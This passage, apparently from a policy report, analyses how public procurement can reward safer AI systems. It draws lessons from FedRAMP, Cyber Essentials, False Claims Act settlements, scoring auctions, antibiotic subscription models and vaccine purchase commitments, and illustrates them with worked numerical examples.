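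GAO's 2019 audit found that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed had used cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation. If officials can ignore an entry condition when they want a product quickly, suppliers have less reason to pay to meet it. The audit also found a large increase in authorisations, so the condition did affect many purchases.

Authorisation does not prevent every serious failure either. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials, although Microsoft's government cloud services had FedRAMP authorisation. A federal review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Authorised services may still be safer than others despite this breach, but agencies that rely on the same assessment are all exposed to any flaw the assessor missed.

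In March 2025 GSA, which runs FedRAMP, announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. It replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks that can run continuously, and its first pilot let providers apply without an agency sponsor. By mid-2025 FedRAMP had authorised more than 400 services. GSA said it had approved over 100 of them in that fiscal year, more than twice as many as in the year before, and its final review took about five weeks. These figures show that the process became faster, but GSA would also need to compare later breaches to judge whether faster approval made services more or less secure.

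### Cyber Essentials and its insurance statistic

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme requires much less of suppliers. The government launched it in 2014 and makes it a condition of some central government contracts, mainly those that involve personal or sensitive information. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access and protection from malicious software. For the basic certificate, a firm answers questions about its controls and a certification body reviews the answers. Prices start at a little over £300. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a hands-on technical test.

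The controls should stop many simple attacks. Researchers at Lancaster University assessed whether hackers could use 200 known software flaws against typical small-business networks. They judged that the five controls would at least partly block nearly all of the attacks. That result assumes that firms apply the controls correctly, which a questionnaire cannot guarantee. The study also considered attacks that use widely available tools, not sophisticated attacks.

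The government's 2024 evaluation relied heavily on what users said about the scheme, and most users were confident that it protected them from common attacks. The government also says that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. If the certificate caused this difference, requiring it would be very good value, since it costs a few hundred pounds.

Certified firms could make 92% fewer claims even if certification prevented none, because careful firms may be more likely to certify. Suppose that 0.5% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, whether or not they certify. If only careful firms certify, the certified group has a claim rate of 0.5%. If 40% of the remaining firms are careful, the uncertified group has a claim rate of 6.2%, so the certified group's rate is 92% lower.

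These rates are invented, and the Lancaster results make a true effect of zero unlikely. Better evidence could come from firms that certified only because a government contract required it, rather than out of caution. The government could compare their claims before and after certification with those of similar firms that had no such contract. It could also offer free certification to a random selection of firms. An insurer can use the 92% figure to identify safer customers, whatever its cause, but a government needs to know whether requiring other firms to certify would make them safer.

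### Penalties for false statements

The US government can use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to punish suppliers that lie about their security. A firm that knowingly makes a false claim for payment may owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a firm cannot safely sign a statement without checking it. Whistleblowers can bring a case themselves and receive a share of any money recovered.

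The defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6M in March 2025. According to the Justice Department, the company had given itself a security score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the true score was −142, on a scale that goes down to −203. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

A larger settlement followed on 3 November 2026, when ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13M over contracts with the army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the government accused the companies of lacking required security plans and controls, submitting inaccurate assessments, and storing sensitive documents with a cloud provider without making sure it met a standard equivalent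 to FedRAMP's. The allegations did not identify any cyberattack or data breach, so a supplier can face a penalty for a false statement before anyone suffers harm.

These penalties change the calculation that made overclaiming attractive in the NHS Maternity Incentive Scheme. Suppose a false statement saves a supplier $1.0M and costs the government the same amount. If the supplier only has to repay the $1.0M, lying is profitable unless detection is certain. If it must pay three times that sum, lying stops being profitable once the chance of detection exceeds one in three, or one in two if it can settle for double.

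False security claims are still hard to detect when only the supplier has examined its systems. MORSECORP's consultant produced a score that contradicted the company's own, and an outside assessment could do the same for other firms. The Pentagon has suspended these assessments, which makes the False Claims Act more important but removes a source of evidence for enforcing it. Enforcement is also slow. The ILC companies settled almost nine years after the alleged conduct began in January 2018.

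### What carries over to AI

Shared assessment should work for the parts of an AI system that stay the same across agencies. Suppose a review of a model's security and emergency controls costs $2.0M, and a local test of benefit decisions costs $234,000. If 20 agencies split the cost of the review equally and each runs its own local test, each pays $334,000 instead of $2.234M. They still need the local tests because a model that handles tax letters well may misread medical evidence in a disability claim. FedRAMP authorisation can give an agency evidence that an AI service protects its data, but it doesn't measure how often the service wrongly refuses a claim.

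Penalties for false statements also carry over to AI purchasing, if the statements are specific enough to be proved false. A court could hardly decide whether a supplier lied when it called its system "responsible". The agency could instead ask System B's supplier to attest that it has disclosed every failed test of the system's emergency stop, and that it did not train the system on the agency's secret test claims. The agency cannot easily check these facts, but the supplier's engineers can, and a reward might persuade one of them to report a lie.

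Smaller suppliers need help with the fixed costs. A government could give them longer to comply, but experience with CMMC suggests that it should also limit the full requirements to uses that could cause serious harm. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper from Georgetown University's technology policy centre CSET, similarly recommends that the government sort AI systems by risk and reserve expensive audits for those that need them. Private auditors could do the audits, but officials should make the final decision. A small firm that builds a claims system on a larger company's model could also reuse an assessment of that model and pay only to test what it has added.

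The list of controls is the hardest part to copy for AI. An assessor can check whether a login page requires a second proof of identity, and the result will usually still hold tomorrow. But testers can find out that System A gets 0.4% of claims wrong only by running it on many claims, and they have to repeat the test when the model or the claims change.

Even lists of security requirements go out of date. GAO notes that CMMC still used a 2020 version of the federal standard after a new one was published in May 2024, and that updating the training and exams for assessors could take up to a year. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI agents have eight-month development cycles, so a three-year certificate for an agent would span four or five of them. An AI entry condition could use a fixed list for records, access and emergency controls, but the system's decisions would need repeated testing.

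## Giving safer systems an advantage when bids are compared

Once a supplier meets an entry condition, the condition doesn't reward it for making its system any safer. In the hypothetical benefits purchase, if the agency accepts any error rate below 0.5%, System A (0.4%) and System B (0.2%) both qualify, and an official who then takes the lowest price buys A. Bid scoring can reward B's lower error rate, and suppliers know before they bid how much extra safety is worth.

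### Three ways to score a bid

The most direct method is to add each system's expected loss to its price, which gives totals of $17.0M for A and $15.5M for B. B wins, and its supplier could have charged almost $13.5M and still won.

US highway departments use a similar method called "A+B bidding". They multiply the number of days each builder needs by the daily cost of delay to road users, then add the result to the builder's price. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) reports that 38 states used it by 2003 for large projects where time was critical. Suppose one builder bids $20.0M and 200 days, and another bids $21.0M and 150 days. If delay costs $30,000 a day, the totals are $26.0M and $25.5M, so the second builder wins despite the higher price. Drivers are not party to the contract, just as benefit claimants are not, and adding the cost of delay includes drivers'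 losses in the comparison.

A price preference is simpler. The agency reduces a certified supplier's bid by a fixed percentage when it compares bids, but pays the full price if that supplier wins. With a 10% preference, the agency would treat B's $12.0M bid as $10.8M, and A would still win. B would need a preference of more than 16.7% to win.

A percentage has no connection to the harm. Ten percent of $12.0M is $1.2M whether the system decides benefit claims or drafts meeting notes. The agency could instead deduct a fixed sum based on the harm that the safer system prevents. Deducting the full $3.5M difference in expected loss would give the same result as the first method.

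Many public buyers award points to bids. Suppose an agency gives up to 70 points for price and 30 for safety, with price points equal to 70 × (lowest bid ÷ this bid). A gets 70 price points and B gets 58.3, so B needs over 11.7 more safety points than A to win.

| Method | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price plus expected loss | $17.0M | $15.5M | B |
| 10% price preference for B | $10.0M | $10.8M | A |
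| 70 points for price, 30 for safety | 70 + safety points | 58.3 + safety points | B, if it earns over 11.7 more safety points |

Another flaw in this common points formula is that a losing bid can change the winner. Suppose A earns 15 safety points and B earns 25, and A wins by 85 points to 83.3. Now a third supplier offers an unsafe system for $8.0M and earns no safety points. Its low price cuts A's price points to 56 and B's to 46.7. The third supplier scores 70, A scores 71 and B wins with 71.7, although neither A nor B has changed its bid. A supplier could exploit this by persuading another firm to submit a cheap bid that it expects to lose.

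### When the estimates are wrong

The expected-loss method avoids these problems, but it depends on estimates that may be far from the truth. Suppose the agency knows each system's chance of a severe incident only to within a factor of three. A's chance could be as low as 0.67% a year, which would lower its total to $15.0M. B's could be as high as 3%, which would raise its total to $18.5M. If both were true, the ranking would reverse, and the agency would have paid more for the riskier system.

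This reversal comes from errors that differ between the two systems, for example because one supplier wrote a more persuasive safety case. If the errors are independent, and each true probability is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 23% chance that A is less likely than B to have a severe incident. Errors that affect both estimates equally do not cause the reversal. If the agency's method understates both probabilities threefold, the true totals are $23.0M for A and $18.5M for B, and B is still the better purchase.

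In this purchase, B's savings on routine errors exactly cancel its higher price, so B is the better choice whenever its chance of a severe incident is lower than A's. The agency does not need to know whether those chances are 2% and 1% or 6% and 3%. It should concentrate on checking which system has the better safeguards, with the same assessor running the same tests on both.

The agency can also avoid false precision by publishing a fixed credit for each safety tier. It might deduct $2.0M for the lower routine error rate, which it can measure well, and $1.0M for independently tested safeguards against severe incidents. B's bid would then count as $9.0M against A's $10.0M. The size of the second credit is still a judgment, but the agency would make it before seeing the bids and apply it to every supplier.

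### What auction theory adds

Economists have studied how suppliers respond to such rules. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) modelled government purchases in which firms bid on both price and quality. Asker and Cantillon extended the theory to suppliers whose costs differ in several ways. For example, one supplier might build a basic system cheaply but find it expensive to make safe, while another might spend more on the basic system and less on making it safe.

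In their model, the buyer gives each bid the score φ(*Q*) − *p*, where *p* is the price, *Q* is the quality and φ(*Q*) is the published value of that quality in dollars. Whatever score a supplier needs to win, it earns the most profit by choosing the quality that maximises

φ(*Q*) − *c*(*Q*)

where *c*(*Q*) is its own cost. If the agency subtracts expected loss from the score, each supplier will choose the same level of care as in Shavell's standard model of liability, but here the incentive comes before any harm.

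Asker and Cantillon prove that a buyer always does better by using a scoring rule that reflects its true preferences than by setting minimum standards and taking the lowest price. With minimum standards, every supplier offers exactly the minimum, including those that could exceed it at little cost.

To illustrate the gain, suppose two new suppliers can each offer a system that just meets the standard, with an expected loss of $7.0M, or pay extra to halve that loss.

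| Invented costs | Supplier X | Supplier Y |
|---|---|---|
| System that just meets the standard | $9.0M | $9.5M |
| Extra cost of halving the expected loss | $1.0M | $2.0M |

Suppose the suppliers bid openly until one drops out. If only price counts, X wins at just under $9.5M, and price plus expected loss comes to $16.5M. If the agency also counts expected loss, both suppliers offer the safer system. Y can't go below a total of $15.0M, so X wins with a price of about $11.5M and an expected loss of $3.5M, which lowers the total by $1.5M. X's profit rises from $0.5M to $1.5M, which gives other suppliers a reason to look for cheap ways to improve safety.

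Che also found that the buyer can save money by rewarding quality at less than its full value. Suppose the agency credits the safer system with only half of the $3.5M it saves. Y would no longer find the improvement worthwhile, and X would have to cut its price to about $11.25M to win. The total would fall by another $0.25M. But if the credit dropped below $1.0M, X would stop offering the safer system and the total would return to $16.5M. The agency rarely knows this threshold. The $0.25M is also only a transfer from X to the taxpayer, so a government concerned with the loss to society has little reason to risk losing the safer system.

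The proof assumes that the contract can specify and enforce quality. Asker and Cantillon warn that if it can enforce only some kinds of quality, suppliers may neglect the others, a problem Holmström and Milgrom described. The result therefore applies much better to routine errors than to severe incidents. The proof also compares scoring with a minimum standard used alone, so it does not justify dropping an entry condition that guards against disasters nobody can score accurately.

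Asker and Cantillon (2010) found that scoring auctions give buyers a better result than negotiating with suppliers one at a time, which some agencies prefer. Negotiation gives the buyer more flexibility over the product, but competition lowers the price by more than that flexibility is worth.

### Legal limits on the criteria

American and European law both let agencies score safety, within limits. US federal law generally requires a competitive solicitation to state the significant factors the agency will consider, including price, and their relative importance, so an official cannot add a safety bonus after opening the bids. The law refers to price as a cost to the government, so an agency that wants to count harm to claimants would be safest listing it as a separate factor. Congress has also told agencies to avoid, where practicable, choosing the cheapest acceptable bid when they buy information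 technology services.

However, agencies do not have to publish numerical weights, and bidders who know only that safety is "more important than price" cannot work out how much to spend on it. Asker and Cantillon call a competition with an undisclosed scoring rule a "beauty contest". In the two auction formats they compared, a beauty contest was never better for the buyer than a published scoring rule, and in one format it was worse.

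EU law currently lets a buyer choose between price alone and the "most economically advantageous tender", with no minimum weight for quality, according to Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regime*. McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* explains that any criterion must be linked to the subject matter of the contract. A government buying a system to handle benefit claims could clearly score bids on the system's error rate, but probably not on a supplier's donations to AI safety research, because those would not make the system any safer.

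The European Commission proposed new procurement rules on 9 September 2026 that would make quality count for at least 30% of a bid's score, or 50% for labour-intensive contracts. 1848's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* lists technical characteristics and functional merits as possible criteria, which should cover an AI system's error rate. Cyprus Mail's *EU proposes simpler public tender rules, ‘Buy European’ criteria* (2026) reports that buyers would sometimes also have to consider cybersecurity and supply risks.

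The 30% minimum would not guarantee that B wins. Quality would also cover environmental and social aspects, innovation and security of supply, according to National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act*. If safety were worth only 10 of the 30 quality points, it could not make up B's 11.7-point deficit on its own. Buyers could also exclude bids with less than 50% European content by value, which might remove the safest system before scoring began.

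The proposal also has an exception. According to Europalov, a buyer could give quality less weight if it explained how it would secure quality another way, such as through minimum requirements. Officials could then return to combining minimum standards with the lowest price, an approach Asker and Cantillon found inferior. The text may change before EU institutions conclude negotiations, which they aim to do by the end of 2027.

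### Offers of AI for one dollar

*Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* (Edwards, 2025) describes GSA's August 2025 announcement that OpenAI and Anthropic would each give federal agencies access to their AI tools for $1. These were general-purpose tools, but a supplier of a system for deciding benefit claims could make the same kind of offer.

A percentage preference doesn't help against such a bid. Even a 50% preference would only reduce B's $12.0M bid to $6.0M, compared with A's $1. The points formula doesn't help either, because B would get almost none of the 70 points for price, and even a perfect safety score would leave it with about 30 points.

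The expected-loss method at least shows the expected cost of the cheap offer. A's total would be $7.0M and B's would be $15.5M, so B's supplier would have to bid below $3.5M to win. If A really did cost $1 for the whole contract, the agency would be right to choose it, provided A met the entry condition.

A supplier may offer a low price to win customers and then raise it. Suppose A costs $1 in the first year and $14.0M in each of the next two. Over three years, its price and expected loss total $49.0M, compared with $46.5M for B. An agency should compare costs over the whole period it expects to use the system and include the cost of leaving. If the supplier will not commit to later prices, the agency should estimate them itself.

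Edwards argues that the low price leaves out other costs. Staff have to correct the AI's mistakes on top of their normal work, agencies may become dependent on two companies, and a breach at either company could expose sensitive data. She gives no estimate of these costs. An agency could measure the staff time in a trial and include it in the total, but the cost of dependence is harder to estimate because it varies with what rivals will offer when the contract ends.

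The agency could also fix the price and let suppliers compete only on quality, which the EU proposal would explicitly allow. If it offered $12.0M to whichever supplier proved its system safest, a $1 bid would have no advantage. Health officials face a related choice when they score new antibiotics to decide what to pay for them. A fixed price would suit a government that knows roughly what a good system costs, since it would overpay if it set the price too high.

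### Whether public buyers can change the market

Even a well-designed reward may be too small to influence a leading AI developer. The US federal government buys nearly $700 billion of goods and services a year, according to *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024), but a developer will care only about the part spent on AI. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth $200 million. For a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, that would be 0.4% of one year's sales, even if all the money arrived in that year.

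A firm that builds claims systems for governments may depend on public contracts for most of its income, so bid scoring could strongly affect how it tests and monitors its product. Bid scoring would have less effect on the underlying model, which the firm may buy from a developer with many larger customers.

Polsky and Doty argue that public standards can spread because technology firms do not want to sell different systems to different states or cities. By March 2024, more than 150 state and local agencies had joined the GovAI Coalition, which publishes a shared form for suppliers to describe a system's data, accuracy and bias. The form would help agencies score bids. When one agency was comparing translation software, a supplier refused to disclose its software's accuracy, calling the figure proprietary. An agency could give zero safety points for any result that a supplier keeps secret.

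The argument that firms will avoid separate versions is less certain for the largest developers. For example, Anthropic had a separate usage policy for the Pentagon's use of Claude. Developers may also find it easier to add safeguards for one customer than to change a model for everyone.

Stronger evidence that public standards can spread comes from construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required new municipal buildings to meet a green standard, usually LEED, a private certification scheme. The rules covered only the cities' own buildings, so if private developers also began to use LEED, the rules' effect had spread beyond government purchases.

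The study covers 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. It matches 26 cities that adopted such a rule with 180 that did not, using population and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a sign of local environmental preferences. In the adopting cities, private developers registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED certification for each year the rule had existed, which the study describes as a 30% increase. That is considerably lower than the estimate from an earlier version of the study. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, which summarises that version, reports that LEED spread nearly twice as fast in adopting cities.

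Another comparison was between 80 cities that bordered an adopting city and 291 similar cities that did not. Private registrations rose by 12% in the neighbouring cities, although those cities had no rule. This makes it less likely that the main result came from adopting cities giving green developers faster permits.

Simcoe and Toffel think the rules solved a coordination problem. Developers hesitated to build to LEED standards without local experts, and architects and engineers hesitated to train without clients. A city's rule guaranteed some demand. The number of newly accredited professionals rose by about nine a year in adopting cities, though this result was only weakly significant. The effect on buildings was no larger in cities with stronger environmental preferences, so the rules probably did more than make existing enthusiasts aware of LEED.

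Comparing each city with itself before and after its rule gives weaker evidence. The estimated increase in private registrations was then statistically significant in neighbouring cities but not in the adopting cities themselves. Matching also cannot rule out unmeasured differences between cities that adopted a rule and those that did not.

AI has a similar coordination problem, since suppliers may not pay for independent safety assessments until buyers want them, and assessors may not hire staff until suppliers pay. The shortage of CMMC assessors suggests that governments need to let the number of AI assessors grow before they make assessment compulsory. Bid scoring could help by rewarding suppliers that get assessed early without excluding the rest.

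Other conditions in the study helped LEED spread more than they would help AI safety. Federal, state and local government accounted for 26% of spending on maintenance and repair construction, while public agencies probably account for a much smaller share of a leading AI developer's sales. LEED was also new, and certified buildings could be rented for 3% to 5% more, whereas private buyers of AI gain less from safeguards that mainly protect other people.

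Simcoe and Toffel measured how widely certificates spread but did not measure how much energy the buildings saved. They warn that a government can lock a market into a poor standard, and that a sharp pass mark may lead suppliers to do just enough to pass. The Californian rules set requirements rather than awarding scores, so the study provides no direct evidence about scoring. For AI, the study supports using public contracts to create demand for safety assessments, but the spread of these assessments can make private systems safer only if the assessments measure actual harm.

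## Paying for proven results, as health systems do with medicines

Bid scoring rewards the safest system on offer, but it may give companies little reason to develop a safer one. Health systems have long had this problem with medicines. They have responded by basing payment on a drug's assessed value instead of its sales, and by promising to buy vaccines before companies have finished developing them. Some also pay less when a treatment works less well than expected.

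### England's subscription for antibiotics

Hospitals try to keep new antibiotics in reserve, because bacteria become resistant to drugs that are used often. A company paid per dose therefore earns little from a drug that may later save many lives. Resistance may also become serious only after the patent expires, when makers of generic copies collect the revenue, as Hawkins, Towse and Adler (2025) point out in *Missing Pieces of the Puzzle to Address Market Failures for Antibiotics*.

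England's NHS has tried paying a fixed yearly fee instead. It tested this with NICE, the body that assesses whether treatments are worth their cost, on Pfizer's ceftazidime–avibactam and Shionogi's cefiderocol. NICE's *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK* dates the first contracts to July 2022. Each was worth up to £10M a year for three years, extendable to ten, according to *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* (Anderson, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026). The Pharmacist reported that about 1,700 patients a year would be eligible for the two drugs. That is up to about £11,800 per eligible patient, and the NHS would pay the same total if doctors treated half as many.

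For the pilot, a NICE committee estimated each drug's value to the NHS over 20 years in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. The committee assigned at least 60% of that value to the first ten years, a typical period of patent protection. The £10M limit came from an estimate of Britain's fair share of the worldwide cost of developing an antibiotic.

Protection against a sudden, large rise in resistance was the hardest part to value. In one scenario for ceftazidime–avibactam, such a rise had a 1% chance of occurring within ten years, and the drug would save 5,839 QALYs if it did. The expected saving is 1% of that, or 58 QALYs, worth about £1.2M at £20,000 each. Hawkins and colleagues argue that society might reasonably pay more than this, as householders pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fires on average.

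They estimate that this insurance could be worth at most £115.6M, the value of the other 5,781 QALYs, but they don't recommend paying that much. It would be like paying almost the full value of a house to insure it against a 1% chance of fire. The right premium is probably much closer to £1.2M, but nobody has established how much risk the public wants the NHS to insure against. The benefits agency faces the same question if it considers paying more than $3.0M a year to remove System A's 2% chance of a $150M incident.

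### From estimates to points

After the pilot, NHS England and NICE replaced the QALY estimates with a points system. The consultation version, NHS England's *Antimicrobial Products Subscription Model* (2023), has 17 criteria in three groups. Clinical experts chose the most important criterion, rated the others against it, and then agreed on weights in a workshop. The total score out of 100 is

score = 0.45*E* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*H*

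*E* is the drug's score for effectiveness and unmet clinical need, *P* covers pharmacological benefits such as a new way of attacking bacteria, and *H* covers benefits to the health system, such as shorter hospital stays. The score determines the fee. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* sets out four fee bands for England.

| Band | Share of the maximum score | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
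| 1: Breakthrough | 80% or more | £20M |
| 2: Critical | 70% to 79% | £15M |
| 3: Priority | 60% to 69% | £10M |
| 4: Important | 50% to 59% | £5M |

Suppose a drug scores 90 for *E*, 60 for *P* and 70 for *H*. Its total is 76.5, which earns the company £15M a year. Raising *H* to 82 would bring the total to 80.1 and add £5M a year to the fee, but a smaller improvement would add nothing.

A weighted average also lets a high score in one group make up for a low score in another. Under the 2023 weights, a drug that scored only 60 for effectiveness and unmet need could still reach the top band with full marks elsewhere. An AI scheme that copied this formula might give its highest reward to a fast, convenient system with weak safeguards against severe incidents, so it would need a minimum score for those safeguards.

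NHS England says the points system rewards insurance value by giving more points to drugs that work against the most threatening bacteria. Hawkins and colleagues question how well a score can capture that value and want the NHS to return to QALYs once research allows.

In return for the fee, companies must also guarantee supply, limit their promotion to educating doctors, and stop linking sales staff's pay to antibiotic sales. An independent assessor must confirm that their factories meet environmental standards. Contracts last three years and can be extended to as many as 15. The NHS can move a drug up or down a band, or end the contract, as the drug's value changes. It gets some of the evidence from a national registry of patients who receive new antibiotics. According to *The UK Antimicrobial Registry (UKAR)*, recruitment began in May 2023, ten months after the first contracts.

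The new scheme has been slow to start. NHS England's *Antimicrobial Products Subscription Model* (2024) dates the first tender to 12 August 2024, and the guidance had predicted six to eight months from advertisement to signed contracts. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* said contracts were expected to start in March 2026. In June 2026, Hodgson said in a ministerial answer (*Antimicrobials*, 2026) that awards were likely in November and that contracts would start in the first quarter of 2027, about two and a half years after the tender opened. If AI agents have eight-month development cycles, as Trout and colleagues estimate, the system assessed by an equally slow AI scheme would be almost four generations old by the time the scheme paid.

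It is too early to know whether the subscription will lead to new antibiotics, although *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by British MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, praises the model's design as "world-leading". Pfizer and Shionogi had already developed the two pilot drugs, so the fees could not have caused their invention.

The fees may also be too small to change what companies develop. England would pay at most £300 million (roughly $400 million) over 15 years. Hawkins and colleagues cite estimates that a company needs $2 billion to $4 billion to cover its costs and failed attempts, so other countries would have to pay most of the reward. Sweden guarantees only about €400,000 a year for each of five antibiotics. This buys reliable access, with stock kept in a Swedish warehouse and dispatched by the next working day, but it would hardly pay for research.

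Anderson and colleagues, who include staff of NICE and Shionogi, counted 28 schemes in force or in preparation worldwide. They warn that differences in the schemes' criteria may confuse developers. On 25 November 2026, the European Union adopted a reform that includes a voluntary subscription model, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*.

### Promising to buy a vaccine

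An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at a stated price if someone supplies one that meets a stated standard. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among young children in poor countries. To qualify, a vaccine had to cover the right strains of the bacterium and pass an assessment by the World Health Organization. The World Bank agreed to pay even if a donor defaulted, which made the promise more credible to companies.

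Companies received $7.00 a dose at first, of which the fund paid $3.50. In return they agreed to supply the vaccine for ten years and to charge no more than $3.50 after their share of the fund ran out. The target was 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million doses a year would get 15% of the fund, or $225M. That would subsidise about 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply, and the company would sell at the lower price for the rest of the ten years.

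Pfizer and GSK supplied the first vaccines. The Serum Institute of India joined them in 2020, charging $2 a dose. The economist Michael Kremer, an early advocate of such commitments, and two colleagues estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives. They also found that pneumococcal vaccination in the poorest countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than vaccination against rotavirus, which had no such commitment.

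Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that donors had overpaid Pfizer and GSK. Both companies already had vaccines in late development when donors made the pledge, and both could expect large sales in rich countries. The estimate of lives saved doesn't settle the dispute, because it measures the effect of the vaccines, which some children would have received without the pledge. The comparison with rotavirus is better evidence, although the two vaccines also had different supply problems. The commitment probably sped up delivery, but it provides little evidence that such a promise can lead to an invention.

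### Operation Warp Speed

The US government supported invention more directly in 2020 through Operation Warp Speed, its COVID-19 vaccine programme. It backed six candidates before anyone knew which would work. If each had an independent 30% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success would be 88%.

The contracts divided the risk differently. Pfizer agreed to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, but the government would pay only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Moderna also received public money for its trials, which taxpayers would have lost if its vaccine had failed. The FDA authorised both vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Two of the six candidates never received US authorisation. Worldwide demand also gave companies a strong reason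 to hurry, so it's hard to know how much time the programme saved.

Vaccine makers were also protected from almost all lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct. Injured people could apply to a federal compensation fund, which has a one-year deadline and has rejected most of the claims it has decided. With less risk of being sued, companies had less reason to hesitate but also less reason to take care. The FDA partly made up for this by requiring Pfizer and Moderna each to test their vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers before selling them. No regulator requires such trials of an AI claims agent, so a government that copied the purchase contracts for AI would have good reason not to copy the legal protection.

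### Paying less when a treatment disappoints

Buyers can also set a provisional price and change it when results arrive. Britain tried this in 2002 with drugs for multiple sclerosis. NICE had decided that the drugs' uncertain benefits did not justify their cost. The health department agreed to pay for them anyway and to follow more than 5,000 patients for ten years. If the benefits fell short, companies would cut their prices to keep the cost per QALY at or below £36,000.

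In an invented example, a drug that gives a patient 0.20 QALYs a year could cost £7,200 a year under this rule. If the monitoring found a gain of only 0.15 QALYs, the price would have to fall to £5,400.

The first results appeared in 2009, seven years after the scheme began, and seemed to show that treated patients had deteriorated faster than untreated ones. But every patient in the scheme took the drugs, so researchers had used historical patient records from Ontario for comparison, and those records left out temporary improvements in patients' condition. The scheme's scientific advisers said it was too early to cut prices. In 2010, the health economist James Raftery called the scheme a costly failure.

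Researchers then switched to records from British Columbia, and later results were more favourable. The ten-year analysis found that the drugs slowed disability, though the size of the benefit still depended heavily on the statistical model. It was published more than 15 years after the scheme began, by which time doctors had newer drugs to prescribe.

A benefits agency could measure routine errors much faster with monthly rechecks, but it would have to agree on the comparison before signing. If System B's error rate rose during a year when claims became more complicated, its supplier would blame the claims. The agency could settle the argument by having officials decide a random sample of the same claims without seeing B's answers.

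### One assessment for many buyers

Many countries and aid agencies lack the staff to inspect every drug factory. WHO has offered a shared assessment, called prequalification, for vaccines since 1987 and for medicines since 2001. Its experts review the evidence for a product, inspect the factory and may test samples. UN agencies such as UNICEF rely on the result when they invite bids. The $1.5 billion pneumococcal fund also relied on prequalification, which allowed the Serum Institute to compete with far larger companies.

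A prequalified manufacturer must report significant changes to its product or factory and may need approval before making them. WHO can also withdraw its approval. In 2004 it did so for several HIV medicines made by the Indian companies Cipla and Ranbaxy, after finding flaws in the laboratory studies meant to show that the medicines matched the original drugs.

FedRAMP already gives US agencies a shared assessment of cloud security, but the rule on changes would be especially useful for AI. If the supplier of a shared claims system replaced the underlying model, one assessor could examine the new version and notify every agency. However, a withdrawal could leave all of them without a system on the same day.

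### Shortages of generic drugs

Approval alone doesn't protect buyers who then choose on price. In 2019 a task force led by the FDA examined 163 drugs that went into shortage in the United States between 2013 and 2017. Manufacturing or quality problems had caused 62% of the shortages. Hospitals could see the price of a generic drug but not how well its maker maintained the factory, so careful manufacturers could not charge more.

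Suppose a hospital group needs 100,000 vials a year. One factory charges $10 a vial and has a 5% chance of shutting down each year, and a better one charges $11 and has a 2% chance. If a shutdown costs the group $5M, the better factory cuts its expected loss by $150,000 a year for an extra $100,000. A buyer who can't compare the factories' shutdown risks will choose the cheaper vial. Over time, low prices drive out other manufacturers, and each remaining factory becomes harder to replace. In 2023 American hospitals ran short of the cancer drug cisplatin after Intas, an Indian company that supplied about half the US market, halted production following a critical FDA inspection.

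The task force recommended rating factories on the maturity of their quality management, meaning how far their practices go beyond the legal minimum. The FDA has since developed a voluntary assessment that covers areas including managers' commitment to quality and plans for keeping production going. It invited up to nine manufacturers to try the assessment in 2024. Companies received feedback, but hospitals got no public rating to use when comparing bids, so the trials could not correct the problem the task force had identified.

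Public buyers of AI could create the same problem by setting an entry condition and then choosing the cheapest supplier that meets it. A supplier could meet the condition while spending less on monitoring, backup systems and staff who can restore the service. Agencies would discover this only when the system failed, perhaps after safer competitors had left the market.

### A purchase promise for AI

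Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed as a precedent for an "AI Safety Charter". The charter would give firms that lead on safety priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. But priority does not guarantee sales, so a company could not count on it to recover its costs. Simpler compliance might also remove checks that would have revealed a problem at a firm with a good reputation.

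A promise to buy would give developers a firmer incentive. Suppose ten agencies use systems like System A and want one that costs the same but makes half as many routine errors. Each agency's expected loss would fall by $2.0M a year, or $10M over five years. If a developer must spend $20M on the attempt and has a 40% chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile only if the reward for success is at least $50M. No single agency would offer that much, but the ten could contribute $5M each and still come out $5M ahead apiece.

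If a second developer with the same costs and an independent 40% chance of passing also competed, and each was equally likely to win if both passed, each would have a 32% chance of winning. The reward would then have to be $62.5M, but the chance that at least one system passed would rise from 40% to 64%.

The agencies would publish the standard in advance, for example an error rate below 0.2% on secret claims chosen by an independent assessor. They would also have to make the promise legally binding, or developers might fear a reversal like the suspension of CMMC assessments.

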